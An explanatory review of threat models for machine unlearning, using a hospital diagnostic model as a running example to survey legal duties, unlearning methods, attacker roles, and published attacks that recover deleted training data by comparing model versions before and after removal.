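# Threat models for machine unlearning: attacks by servers and by participants

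## What machine unlearning does and how it can be attacked

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. Cao and Yang introduced the idea, according to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), and much of the research since then has looked for ways to do it without rebuilding the whole model. Most requests come from people who want their personal data removed. But someone who compares the model before and after unlearning can sometimes work out what the operator removed, and someone who can submit deletion requests can use them to damage the model.

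### Why data has to come out of a model

Much of the legal pressure to remove data from models comes from Europe. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, such as when they withdraw consent or the organisation no longer needs the data. Copyright owners also want material removed from models, as do operators who discover that some of their data was wrong. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, mention healthcare, navigation and forensics as fields where outdated or incorrect training data makes a model unsafe.

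Suppose a hospital has used chest scans from 100,000 patients to train a model that diagnoses lung disease. Other clinics send scans to the model over the internet and get back a probability for each diagnosis. One patient withdraws her consent and asks the hospital to remove her data. The hospital might try to refuse under Article 17's exceptions for public health and scientific research, but the research exception applies only where erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, which is hard to argue for one patient in 100,000. This example assumes that her request is valid.

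Deleting her database record takes seconds and leaves the model exactly as it was. A neural network turns a scan into a diagnosis by passing numbers through layers of simple calculations, and every connection between layers has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one value affects the next. During training, the hospital's software runs scans through the network in small batches and measures the error of the answers as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, a list showing how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

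w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w is the weights, ∇L(w) is the gradient and η is the step size. After many thousands of steps, the weights are the sum of small changes from the data of every patient in the training set, including the one who now wants their data removed.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, states in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights in a form that someone could later extract. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case whether a trained model is anonymous. If it is not, a person's rights apply to the model as well as to the training set, according to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), from France's data protection authority, the CNIL. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation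 of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report that the EDPB commissioned, accordingly treats erasure as deleting both the data and its influence on the model.

The influence is much harder to delete, because nobody can subtract the changes that the patient's scans made to the weights. Each training step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced, so a scan from the first hour of training affects every later step. The software also shuffles the scans at random, so two training runs on identical data produce different models. The model may even have retained nothing specific to her. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Models in the dark* that a hospital in this position has to examine the model itself, since a list of training data does not show what the model memorised. They add that current methods for doing this are unreliable, which leaves the hospital having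 to remove her influence without knowing how large it is.

### Exact unlearning

Researchers write D for the full training set, D_u for the data to be unlearned and D_r for the remaining data. M(D) is the model the hospital trained, and M(D_r) is the model it would have trained if the patient had never come in. The goal of unlearning is to produce a model, M_u, that closely resembles M(D_r).

Training is random, so M(D_r) is not one fixed object, and "resembles" needs a careful definition. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, define the goal through distributions. A procedure unlearns if the collection of models it produces over many runs is identical to, or indistinguishable from, the collection produced by retraining on D_r many times. Because this standard applies to the procedure, inspecting one finished set of weights cannot show that the hospital met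 it. Shrishak cites work in which training sets with no examples in common led to models with similar weights.

The surest way to meet the standard is to delete D_u and train again from scratch on D_r. This works well for a small model, but with a large one the operator must pay for another full training run whenever somebody leaves. Retraining also requires the operator to still have the training data.

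*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposes a way to reduce retraining time by changing how models are first trained. The method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), divides the data into shards so that each example is in exactly one. The hospital would train a separate model on each shard, share nothing between the models, and combine their answers whenever a clinic sends a scan. Within each shard, it would add the data slice by slice, saving the weights before each new slice. When the patient asks for her data to be removed, the hospital returns to the weights saved just before her slice was added and retrains that one model from there without her data. With 20 shards of 5,000 patients each, a single request takes at most about a twentieth of the time of a full retraining, if training time grows in proportion to the amount of data, as the paper assumes. The gains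 measured in the paper's experiments were smaller. Unlearning ran 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records, 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large and difficult image collection, where the method also lost some accuracy.

The method saves less when many requests arrive together. Twenty requests scattered at random over 20 shards will affect about 13 of them on average, so the hospital has to do most of the work of retraining everything. Shrishak suggests putting the data that people are most likely to want deleted into the same shard, which helps if the hospital can guess who those people are. The hospital has to choose the method before training begins and store all the saved weights. It also often loses some accuracy, because each model sees only a fraction of the patients.

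### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods keep the trained model and adjust its weights. The crudest of them runs training backwards. The hospital computes the gradient on D_u alone and takes a step that raises the loss there:

w_u = w + η ∇L(D_u; w)

The model gets worse at the departing patient's scans, as intended. This takes very little computing, but it can reduce accuracy for everyone else, because the model uses the same weights for their scans and the formula doesn't include a rule for when the hospital should stop.

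An influence-based correction tries to calculate where retraining would have ended up. Suppose training stopped at the lowest point of the loss, where the pull of D_u on the weights exactly balanced the pull of D_r. Without D_u the balance is gone, and the loss on D_r slopes away from that point. The correction estimates how far down the slope the new lowest point lies:

w_u ≈ w + H⁻¹ ∇L(D_u; w)

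H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss summed over the examples in D_r, and it describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. If the loss is quadratic in the weights, the formula gives the retrained weights exactly. A deep network's loss is not quadratic, so some error remains. The method also takes a lot of computation for large models because H has a row and a column for every weight. A model with one million weights has an H with a trillion entries, so in practice operators have to estimate it. One family of methods, certified removal, sets a limit on the accumulated error and retrains the model fully once the corrections exceed it.

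Lawyers disagree about how much of this a patient can demand. Grasshoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who hold that Article 17 entitles her to full retraining because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. The CNIL also regards retraining as the most effective remedy but takes its cost into account. In one of its examples, a public figure asks for removal from a large language model, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the settlement of a person's claim, and the operator has to offer a solution. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts filters on the model's outputs, which leave the data in the weights. The hospital's case is probably closer to the insurer's, because its data is sensitive and a diagnostic model should cost far less to retrain than a large language model.

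### What attackers and defenders work with

What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much they can see. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, like the clinics that use the hospital's model. Grey-box access falls in between. For example, an attacker might know the model's design and have some of the training data but not the weights.

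Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a known example was in a model's training data. It works because models often give more confident answers on examples they were trained on than on new ones. In the usual version, as Liu, Ye and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains imitation models on his own data, so he knows which examples went into them. He then uses these models to learn how outputs differ between training examples and new ones. If the hospital drew its training set from a tuberculosis ward, confirming that a patient's record was in the set reveals that patient's diagnosis.

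In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data, either to make the model worse in general or to cause one particular mistake. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the added examples share a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan. The trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains the trigger and otherwise behaves normally.

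Differential privacy, an important defence, is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of training. In its basic form, a training procedure A satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and for any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

With ε at 0.1, no outcome becomes more than about 10.5 per cent more likely because the patient took part. With ε at 5, an outcome could become 148 times as likely, so "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by adding random noise during training, which reduces accuracy. Shrishak points out that differential privacy does not replace unlearning, because a person's data still contributes to the model, even if only slightly. He describes a compromise in which developers delete each person's records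 on request but keep the model until enough requests have built up, then retire it and train a new one, again with differential privacy.

### Threat models

A threat model is a description of who the attacker is and what they can do. Without one, it makes little sense to ask whether a system is secure. Liu, Ye and colleagues define theirs by the attacker's role in the system, goal and knowledge, and by when the attack happens (during training, during unlearning, or afterwards).

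Suppose a clerk at one of the clinics has a copy of the patient's scan and wants to find out whether she withdrew from the hospital's model. He is an ordinary user with black-box knowledge, and his goal is to obtain private information. He acts after the unlearning, using an answer he saved from before it. The hospital could make his task harder by returning only the name of the likeliest diagnosis, without probabilities. This would not hinder one of the hospital's own engineers, who can open the file and read the weights. The survey's list of roles covers people who contribute data, request deletion or use the model, but it omits the organisation that runs the model, which usually sees more than anyone else.

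### A second model and a way in

Even without unlearning requests, a model can leak its training data, and poisoning can corrupt it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues trace the additional risk of unlearning to the differences between two versions of the model and to the deletion operation itself.

Once the hospital has dealt with the request, the original and unlearned models differ mainly because of one patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original gave her scan a 97 per cent probability of disease and the unlearned model gives it 78 per cent, while the figures for patients who stayed move by a point or two. With only one model, the clerk would have to judge whether 97 per cent is suspiciously high, but with both he can look at the change, which is much more revealing. Better unlearning does not remove the risk from this two-version access. If M_u were a perfect copy of M(D_r), it would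 differ from the original only through her contribution and the randomness of training. Grasshoff and colleagues find the risk in both exact and approximate methods, and Liu, Xiong and colleagues cite experiments in which SISA leaked membership in this way.

The hospital can destroy its own copy of the original model, but not the copies it has handed out. The CNIL expects developers to supply users with an updated version after retraining and to encourage holders of earlier versions to delete or replace them. A clinic that receives the update but keeps the original has both sets of weights on its own computers.

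The deletion operation creates a different kind of vulnerability because it lets patients trigger changes to the finished model, which previously only the hospital's staff could do. Patients also choose which of their data to remove, so an attacker can contribute scans designed to damage the model when they are deleted. The hospital cannot simply refuse all deletion requests, because Article 17 obliges it to act on valid ones. It may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but a request to delete one's own scans will rarely look like either, even when it is part of an attack.

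## Who takes part in unlearning: servers and participants

Liu, Ye and colleagues leave the organisation that runs the model out of their list of attackers, but it is central to their description of an unlearning system. In that description, the server trains the model as its developer and answers queries as the service provider. It deals with several kinds of participants: data contributors supply training data, requesting users ask for deletion, and accessible users send inputs to the model and read its answers.

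The hospital with the lung model does both of the server's jobs. Its patients are data contributors, and the patient who withdraws her consent becomes a requesting user. The clinics and the clerk who works at one of them are accessible users. A party can have several roles at once. If a clinic gave the hospital 200 old scans for training and now relies on the model for diagnoses, it is both a contributor and an accessible user, and it becomes a requesting user if it asks for those scans to be removed. Liu, Ye and colleagues note that attackers generally become more dangerous with each role they add.

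### Phases, goals and knowledge

The survey divides the process into a training phase, an unlearning phase and a post-unlearning phase. A contributor can plant harmful scans during training, a requesting user can submit a harmful request during unlearning, and an accessible user can compare answers afterwards. The phases overlap in a working service. Suppose a clinic sends in a scan while a patient's removal request is still waiting. If the hospital answers the clinic first, the model still contains the patient's data, and an attacker can use the answer for membership inference. If the hospital does the unlearning first, its diagnostic service suffers. Liu, Ye and colleagues describe a defence in which the server decides how urgent a removal is by checking whether the model's answers would differ before and after it.

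They also sort attackers by goal. An untargeted attacker wants the hospital's model to make more mistakes of any kind, as a competitor might. A targeted attacker wants one particular mistake, as with a backdoor. A privacy attacker wants to learn about the data that the hospital removed. A fourth group covers all other goals, including making the server do more computation and making the model less fair.

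The privacy goal is too narrow, because it covers only the removed data. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the attacker uses the two versions of the model to learn about people whose data was not removed. At the hospital, patients who never requested removal could lose some of their privacy when another patient's data is removed.

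The survey uses the familiar labels for an attacker's knowledge but defines white-box strictly. A white-box attacker must know the model's architecture, its weights, the training and unlearning algorithms, and the data. An attacker who knows only some of these counts as grey-box, even if he can read the weights, though the survey doesn't apply this definition consistently.

### Who attacks in the published studies

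Liu, Ye and colleagues tabulate twenty works by the attacker's role, goal, knowledge and phase. Nine concern leaks of private information. In all nine, the attacker is an accessible user, who in four can also request deletion. Another eight concern malicious unlearning, in which the attacker uses deletion requests to damage the model. In all eight, the attacker is a requesting user, who in five also contributes training data. The attacker aims to cause a particular mistake in six of the eight works and mistakes in general in four, with two works covering both.

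Thirteen of the twenty works include a black-box attacker, ten a white-box attacker and five a grey-box attacker, since several works test more than one. Four of the white-box entries are leakage attacks by accessible users. An accessible user sends scans to the hospital and gets answers back, so it is unclear how he would see the weights. He might have downloaded the model, or he might not be a user at all. In one of the four entries, *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker with the weights is the company that hosts the model. The table has no role for that company, so it lists the company as a user. By the survey's own definition, the company isn't a white-box attacker either, because it has the weights but knows neither the training data nor the unlearning method.

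The remaining three works fit the scheme even less well. In one, an attacker plants data that forces the server into full retraining, which takes a lot of computation. The other two describe side effects of unlearning methods, with no attacker involved. One side effect is a loss of fairness in language models. The other is "over-forgetting" in graph neural networks (models for data about connected things, such as friends in a social network), where unlearning removes more than it should. Liu, Ye and colleagues trace over-forgetting to the design of the unlearning algorithm, which the server chooses and runs, but their table lists a data contributor as the attacker.

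The table has no entries for attacks by servers because its scheme cannot record them, so counting the entries doesn't show whether servers attack unlearning systems. The survey's defences also depend on the server not being the attacker. They include showing fewer probabilities, adding noise for differential privacy, and checking that the data in a request was really in the training set. The party in charge of the model would apply all of these, and the hospital has no reason to use them against itself.

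Other surveys don't sort threats by party. Liu, Xiong and colleagues separate attacks that steal information from attacks that break the model. *How secure is forgetting?* (Shafi K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by technique into backdoor, membership inference, adversarial and inversion attacks.

Some papers assume that the server may be dishonest. The server in *SMS* (2025) trains honestly but may only pretend to unlearn, because real unlearning would make its model less accurate. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning, assumes that both the party that trains the model and the data owners may be dishonest. The training party might secretly add data without authorisation or remove data nobody asked it to remove, and the data owners might submit altered data or request deletions to spoil the model.

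### When the server is more than one organisation

Liu, Ye and colleagues mention that the developer and the service provider may be separate entities, but their scheme treats them as one server. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates the model provider, which trains the model, from the hosting server, which runs it for paying users. If the hospital hands its finished model to a cloud company, the company has the weights and a set of test scans but not the training scans. Patients may not want the company to store their scans, and data protection law gives the company its own reason to refuse them. Hu and colleagues cite Meta's fine of 1.2 billion euros in May 2023, which came with an order to stop transferring European Facebook users' data to the United States.

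The cloud company can't retrain because it doesn't have the training scans. It therefore agrees in advance with the hospital on an approximate method that needs only the data to be removed, and the patient uploads her scans with her request. This gives participants a lot of influence, because the cloud company unlearns whatever they upload and has no originals to compare it with. It can test the model's accuracy for each diagnosis afterwards, but by then it has already changed the weights. The paper is about over-unlearning, in which a user alters the uploaded data so that the model loses more than it should.

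*Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, by the same two lead authors, has the same three parties, but the developer does the unlearning. The hospital itself removes the patient's data and uploads a new version of the model, and the cloud company replaces the old version with it. In this paper, either the user or the server could be the attacker. The user can only query the two versions, while the server has the weights of both. The server is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the procedure correctly but tries to learn more from what it sees.

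The cloud company's reason to attack depends on whether it already has the patient's scans. If she uploads them with her request, the company would gain nothing by recovering them from the weights. If the hospital does the unlearning, comparing the weights before and after may be the company's only way to see the scans. The company then has a reason to attempt unlearning inversion, the recovery of deleted data from the difference between two versions of the model.

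Federated learning divides the work differently again. Suppose 20 hospitals want to train a model together without sharing their scans. In the standard procedure, as Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, describe it, a central server sends the current model to some of the hospitals, which it picks at random. Each of these clients trains the model further on its own scans and returns only the change in the weights. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the model:

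w_new = w_old + Σ_k (n_k / n) Δ_k

Δ_k is the change from hospital k, n_k is the number of scans it holds, and n is the total for all the hospitals in that round. The server then starts the next round with w_new.

The scans never leave the hospitals, but they still affect the model's weights. Romandini and colleagues trained a model to recognise birds, with and without one client. Accuracy on new photographs was about the same, at 71 per cent with the client and 69 per cent without. On the client's own training photographs, the model was right 99.5 per cent of the time if the client had taken part and 68 per cent if it had not. A hospital that leaves therefore has good reason to want its data unlearned, and so does a patient at a hospital that stays.

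It is less obvious who should do the unlearning. The server can keep every past update and cancel the departing hospital's, but then it has to know which update came from whom, which is a privacy risk. Some systems keep the server from knowing this by combining the updates cryptographically before it sees them. The departing hospital has the scans and could do the unlearning itself, but it can't check the effect on anyone else's data, and a malicious hospital could plant a backdoor in the process. The other hospitals hold the remaining data, so they usually repair the model afterwards.

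| Arrangement | Who holds the deleted data | Who holds the original weights | Who holds the unlearned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company trains, unlearns and hosts | The requesting user, and the company until it erases its copy | The company, until it erases them | The company |
| A developer unlearns and a separate host serves | The requesting user, and the developer until it erases its copy | The developer and the host, until they erase them | The developer and the host |
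| The host unlearns with data that the user submits | The requesting user, the host once the request arrives, and the developer if it keeps the training set | The host, and the developer if it kept a copy | The host |
| Federated learning | The departing client | The server and every client that received that version | The server and the remaining clients, plus the departing client if it does the unlearning |

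A single company that does everything has the most access of any party in the table, but usually the least use for an inversion attack, because it can look at the scans for as long as it keeps them. The attack makes sense for this company only if it has erased the scans but still has the old weights, perhaps in a backup. The larger worry is that it won't delete anything. A federated server has more use for the attack, since it never had the scans but may have a long history of weights and updates. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) points out that many federated unlearning methods need the server to keep that history.

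### Role and access

A party's role is what it does in the system, which determines what it can change. Its access is which versions of the model it can see, whether it sees their weights or only their outputs, and how much of the data it sees. Liu, Ye and colleagues record roles and knowledge separately, but the role "accessible user" mixes the two because it is defined by having access.

Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, rank adversaries by what they can see of the model rather than by role. A system-agnostic adversary sees nothing of it. An output-aware adversary can submit examples and read the model's outputs. A parameter-aware adversary knows the weights before and after unlearning, which the paper compares to administrator access. The paper separately ranks adversaries by their knowledge of the training data, from "blind"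 adversaries who know none of it, through those who know it, to those who can add their own examples. It also limits how many examples an adversary can have removed and how freely the adversary can choose them.

This ranking describes access more precisely than the survey's three levels, but it covers only sabotage. Its adversary aims only to make the model as inaccurate as possible and can act only through deletion requests. That description fits a patient or a clinic much better than an administrator, who could spoil the model by changing the weights directly. Jasiorski and colleagues concede that some combinations in their scheme make no practical sense. They also note that a large system mixes an attacker's requests with honest ones, which could strengthen or weaken the attack.

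People with the same role can have very different access. The attacker in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* can query both versions of the model. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the recipient of the model can query only the unlearned version, because the party that trains it releases nothing until unlearning is complete. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also limits its attackers to the unlearned version, because a compliant server would take the old one offline at once, but it lets some of them read the unlearned model's weights. This is a reasonable assumption about what a compliant server offers publicly, but the server could still keep the old weights privately, and users may have already saved the old model's answers.

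An attacker who wants to learn something private mainly needs access to the model. In five of the nine leakage works in the survey's table, the attacker has no role beyond using the model. Sabotaging the model requires a role that lets the attacker change it, and every malicious-unlearning attacker in the table can request deletion.

### Insiders, thieves, colluders and auditors

A hospital engineer acting for his own purposes takes on part of the server's role without the hospital's consent. His access depends on his job. If he maintains the live model, he may be able to read both sets of weights but not open the archive of scans, which is also the cloud company's position in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*. An inversion attack may therefore be more useful to him than to the hospital, which can look up the scans in its archive.

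A thief who copies the hospital's files gets some of the server's access, but he can't change the live model or decide what happens to a request. He knows only what the files contained when he copied them. If he broke in before the unlearning, he has only the original weights and would have to break in again to get the unlearned ones. He could also sign up as a clinic and query the new version, which would give him white-box access to the original model and black-box access to the unlearned one. Under the survey's definitions, this would count as grey-box access, a label that also covers someone who knows only the model's architecture.

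When a user and a developer collude, each gains what the other can see. Suppose the cloud company does the unlearning, and a hospital employee gives the clerk a copy of the original weights and some training scans. The clerk can already query the unlearned model, so together they can compare the two versions, which neither could do alone. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (2024) models collusion as a single adversary who controls several parties and knows everything they know. In its two-server system, the adversary may control some of the clients and one server, but never both servers, so the system's privacy depends on the servers not colluding. Hu and colleagues leave out the related case of a user who compromises the host, because they want to measure what unlearning leaks without a break-in.

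An auditor checks whether the server really removed the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) divides the methods for doing this into behavioural ones, which study the model's responses to chosen inputs, and parametric ones, which examine its weights or quantities calculated from them. An auditor may therefore have as little access as the clerk or as much as the engineer, but cannot change the model. Many checks also need the deleted data, so the patient may have to show the auditor the scans she wanted removed.

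She can avoid this by doing the audit herself. In *TAPE* (2025), the requesting user trains imitation models on her own data to learn how a removal should change the outputs, then uses this to judge whether the server has really unlearned. She has to compare answers from before and after the removal, and the clerk makes the same comparison when he wants to find out whether she left. *Dual-View Inference Attack* gives its attacker both versions of the model on the grounds that users can often query both to confirm a deletion. If the hospital keeps the old version available so that patients can check its work, the clerk may be able to query it too.

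## Servers that recover deleted data from model weights

The cloud company that hosts the hospital's model can compare the model's weights from before and after unlearning without breaking in or sending queries. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu and colleagues test how much of a removed image such a company could recover. Their honest-but-curious host has only the two sets of weights and no data similar to the training set.

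### From a change in the weights to an image

The host's attack, unlearning inversion, starts by estimating a gradient. Suppose the hospital removed the patient with one step of gradient ascent, the crude method that raises the loss on her scan. Rearranging the formula for that step gives

w_u − w = η ∇L(D_u; w)

The company knows both terms on the left, so it can subtract them to get the gradient of the loss on her scan, multiplied by a step size η that it doesn't know.

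It then looks for an image that would produce this gradient. The company takes a dummy image x′ with a label y′, runs it through the original model and computes the resulting gradient. It adjusts the pixels to bring that gradient closer to the target, and repeats this many times. Since the company doesn't know the step size, it compares only the directions of the two gradients. The search minimises

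−cos(∇L(x′, y′; w), w_u − w) + α TV(x′)

The first term is lowest when the gradients point the same way. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term penalises images that look like static. α sets the strength of this penalty. Hu and colleagues mostly assume that the host knows the label. A host that doesn't can try each label in turn, or adjust the label along with the pixels during the search, which gave similar results in their tests.

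With a linear model, the company can skip the search. Suppose the model takes two measurements, x = (x₁, x₂), and predicts ŷ = w·x + b, where b is a constant called the bias. With the squared loss ½(ŷ − y)², one step of gradient ascent on the deleted example changes the weights and the bias by

Δw = η(ŷ − y)x  and  Δb = η(ŷ − y)

If the weights change by (0.6, 1.0) and the bias by 0.2, the company can divide the weight change by the bias change to get x = (3, 5), the patient's two measurements. This works because the step size η and the error cancel. If the company also knows that η was 0.1, it can work out that the model's prediction was 2 too high. It can then compute that prediction from the original weights and subtract 2 to get the patient's true y.

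If the hospital removes a second patient in the same step, with measurements (1, 1) and the same error, the weights change by (0.8, 1.2) and the bias by 0.4. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (2, 3), which is the average of the two patients' measurements and matches neither patient. A neural network has far more weights, which give the company more information, but it still has to separate the patients' individual contributions from their sum.

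### What the host recovered

Hu and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs of animals and objects, and on STL-10, which contains larger ones. They used a seven-layer network for the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-18, a deeper standard network, for STL-10. They trained each model on 80 per cent of the training data, which they treated as public, and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the other 20 per cent, which represented the developer's private data and included the examples that were later deleted.

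The exact unlearning method started again from the model trained on public data and repeated the fine-tuning without the deleted example. The approximate method added the deleted example's gradient, suitably scaled, to the final weights.

After approximate unlearning of a single photograph, the host recovered an image clear enough to identify the object. It usually couldn't do so after exact unlearning, because repeating the fine-tuning introduces new randomness that also changes the weights, and the host can't separate that change from the deleted photograph's effect. The attack also recovered chest X-rays in good detail and the 24 numbers describing each applicant in a German credit dataset.

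Exact unlearning did leak when the private dataset was tiny. With eight training images, the host recovered recognisable animals after both exact and approximate unlearning. LPIPS uses a neural network to judge how different two images would look to a person, with lower values meaning a closer match. It averaged 0.339 after exact unlearning and 0.319 after approximate unlearning. The mean squared error, which compares the images pixel by pixel, was slightly lower for exact unlearning, at 0.233 against 0.246. The closest single match by LPIPS, 0.024, also came from exact unlearning. Hu and colleagues conclude that approximate unlearning generally leaks more. The eight-image tests hardly support that conclusion, and the better evidence is that recovery after exact unlearning mostly failed on larger datasets. Eight images is also far fewer than the hospital's 100,000 patients, and the paper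 presents these tests as extreme cases.

The measures need some care too. The exact-unlearning image with the worst LPIPS of the eight, 0.556, still showed the outline of a cat.

Deleting more examples at once made recovery harder, as the linear example suggests. When Hu and colleagues deleted groups of 8, 16 and 32 images from CIFAR-100, few could be recovered in high quality. They also deleted 128 images at once from CIFAR-10 and show five readable recoveries, one with a visible cat's eye, but they selected those five, so the success rate is unclear. Processing deletion requests in batches, as in the compromise Shrishak describes, would probably give patients some protection against this attack. More fine-tuning also made recovery slightly worse, although the tests covered at most three passes through the data.

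The approximate method in these experiments is unusually easy to attack because the entire change in the weights is one example's gradient. Many other methods also train on the remaining data to preserve accuracy, so the weight change mixes the effects of the deleted and remaining data. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, found that inverting this mixture directly gives poor reconstructions, so they built an attack that filters it first. The attacker computes gradients for a small set of examples resembling the training data, once with the original model and once with the unlearned one. The remaining data should produce similar gradients in both models, while the deleted data's influence should be strong only in the original. The attacker removes the part of the weight change that lies along the unlearned model's main gradient directions, keeps the part that lies along the original's,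 and then searches for an image as before.

This improved the reconstructions, but the attacker must know much more. Maheri and colleagues assume the attacker has the unlearning algorithm, all its settings, and suitable examples. A cloud company that only receives the finished weights might have none of this, while one that does the unlearning itself would already know the algorithm.

### Why retraining leaks too

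Retraining alone doesn't protect the hospital's deleted records if the model is simple, even though the host did poorly against exact unlearning. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows this for linear regression. Training a linear regression has one best solution and involves no randomness, so the models before and after retraining differ only because of the deleted record.

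Write w for the weights fitted to everyone and w_u for those fitted without the record (x, y). The bias counts as one more weight, on a feature that always equals 1. Let C be the sum of xxᵀ over all the records, including the deleted one, plus a small term if the hospital penalises large weights. The two fits satisfy

C w = Σ x_i y_i  and  (C − xxᵀ) w_u = Σ x_i y_i − x y

where both sums run over all the records. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

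C(w − w_u) = (y − xᵀw_u) x

The bracket on the right is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record. So when the attacker multiplies the change in the weights by C, the result is a scalar multiple of x. The last entry of x is 1, so dividing the result by its own last entry gives the whole record.

For example, suppose three patients each have one measurement and one outcome. Two of them have (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the patient who leaves has (4, 1). The line through the first two has slope 1 and bias 0. The line that best fits all three has slope 0.25 and bias 0.5, so w − w_u is (−0.75, 0.5). Dividing these numbers directly, as in the gradient-step example, gives −1.5, which is wrong. C has rows (20, 6) and (6, 3), and multiplying w − w_u by it gives (−12, −3). Dividing −12 by −3 gives 4, the measurement of the patient who left.

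An attacker who doesn't have the training data can't compute C, so Bertran and colleagues estimate it from other people's records from the same population. Their attacker therefore knows more than the host in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*. A real host may well have such records. For example, a cloud company could use test scans it holds from the hospital.

Bertran and colleagues trained models to predict income from American census records in three states. They deleted one person at a time, retrained fully, and used the original and retrained models to recover nearly the entire deleted record. Before any deletion, a strong membership inference attack on the same kind of model did little better than guessing whether a person was in the data. Deleting a person's data therefore exposed their record to someone with both models.

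Other models have no such tidy formula, so the attack approximates:

H(w_u − w) ≈ ∇L(D_u; w)

This attack reverses the influence-based correction used for approximate unlearning. The attacker multiplies the difference between the original and retrained weights by the Hessian H to recover the deleted data's gradient. In a classifier, the gradient also reveals the label, because its only negative bias entry is the one for the correct class.

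With this version, Bertran and colleagues recovered images close to the deleted ones from simple classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. Even a model that classified only about half of new CIFAR-10 images correctly leaked recognisable photographs. The attack worked less well on some income classifiers, and in one case it did only about as well as picking the person in the attacker's own sample whose prediction had changed most.

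The method also works when a simple final layer sits on top of a fixed network, a common way to adapt a large pre-trained model to new data. The attacker first recovers the fixed network's output for the deleted example, then searches for an input that produces a matching output. If the hospital built its diagnostic model this way, retraining the final layer without the patient's scan could expose the scan. The randomness of training would be a much greater obstacle if the hospital had trained a deep network from scratch, and neither study recovers an example from a large network retrained that way.

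### Text from language models

Language models fall between these two cases. They are deep networks, but developers often fine-tune the same pre-trained model before and after a deletion, so the two versions share most of their training. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) use "exact unlearning" to mean returning to the pre-trained model and fine-tuning it again without the deleted text.

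A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Wu and colleagues look for tokens that became less likely after the deletion. They score each candidate as

log q = log p_u + s(log p − log p_u)

Here p is the token's probability in the original model, p_u is its probability in the unlearned model, and s sets how far to exaggerate the difference. Suppose a patient's record begins with her name and date of birth. The original model gives "cough" a probability of 0.4 as the next word and "asthma" 0.3, while the unlearned model gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The original model on its own would continue with "cough". With s = 2, the score is p²/p_u, which is 0.4 for "cough" and 0.9 for "asthma", so the attack chooses "asthma". A filter discards tokens with an extremely low probability in the original model, since these can get a high score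 by accident.

The attacker has to know how each passage begins, usually the first half of a sentence or the question in a question-and-answer pair. Wu and colleagues count a success when the attack reproduces the rest exactly. They deleted 10 per cent of the data and tested two fairly small models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B:

| Deleted text | Model | Unlearned model only | Original model only | Both models |
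|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

They also generated 1,000 artificial medical records and deleted 100 of them. An attacker who knew details such as the patient's name, birth date and visit date could extract 14 per cent of the records exactly from the original model, 21 per cent by comparing the original and unlearned models, and none from the unlearned model alone. Unlearning therefore worked against an attacker with only the unlearned model, who gets almost nothing. A server that kept the original model could extract two thirds of what the comparison gave it even if no patient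 had requested deletion, and the requests allowed it to extract the remaining third.

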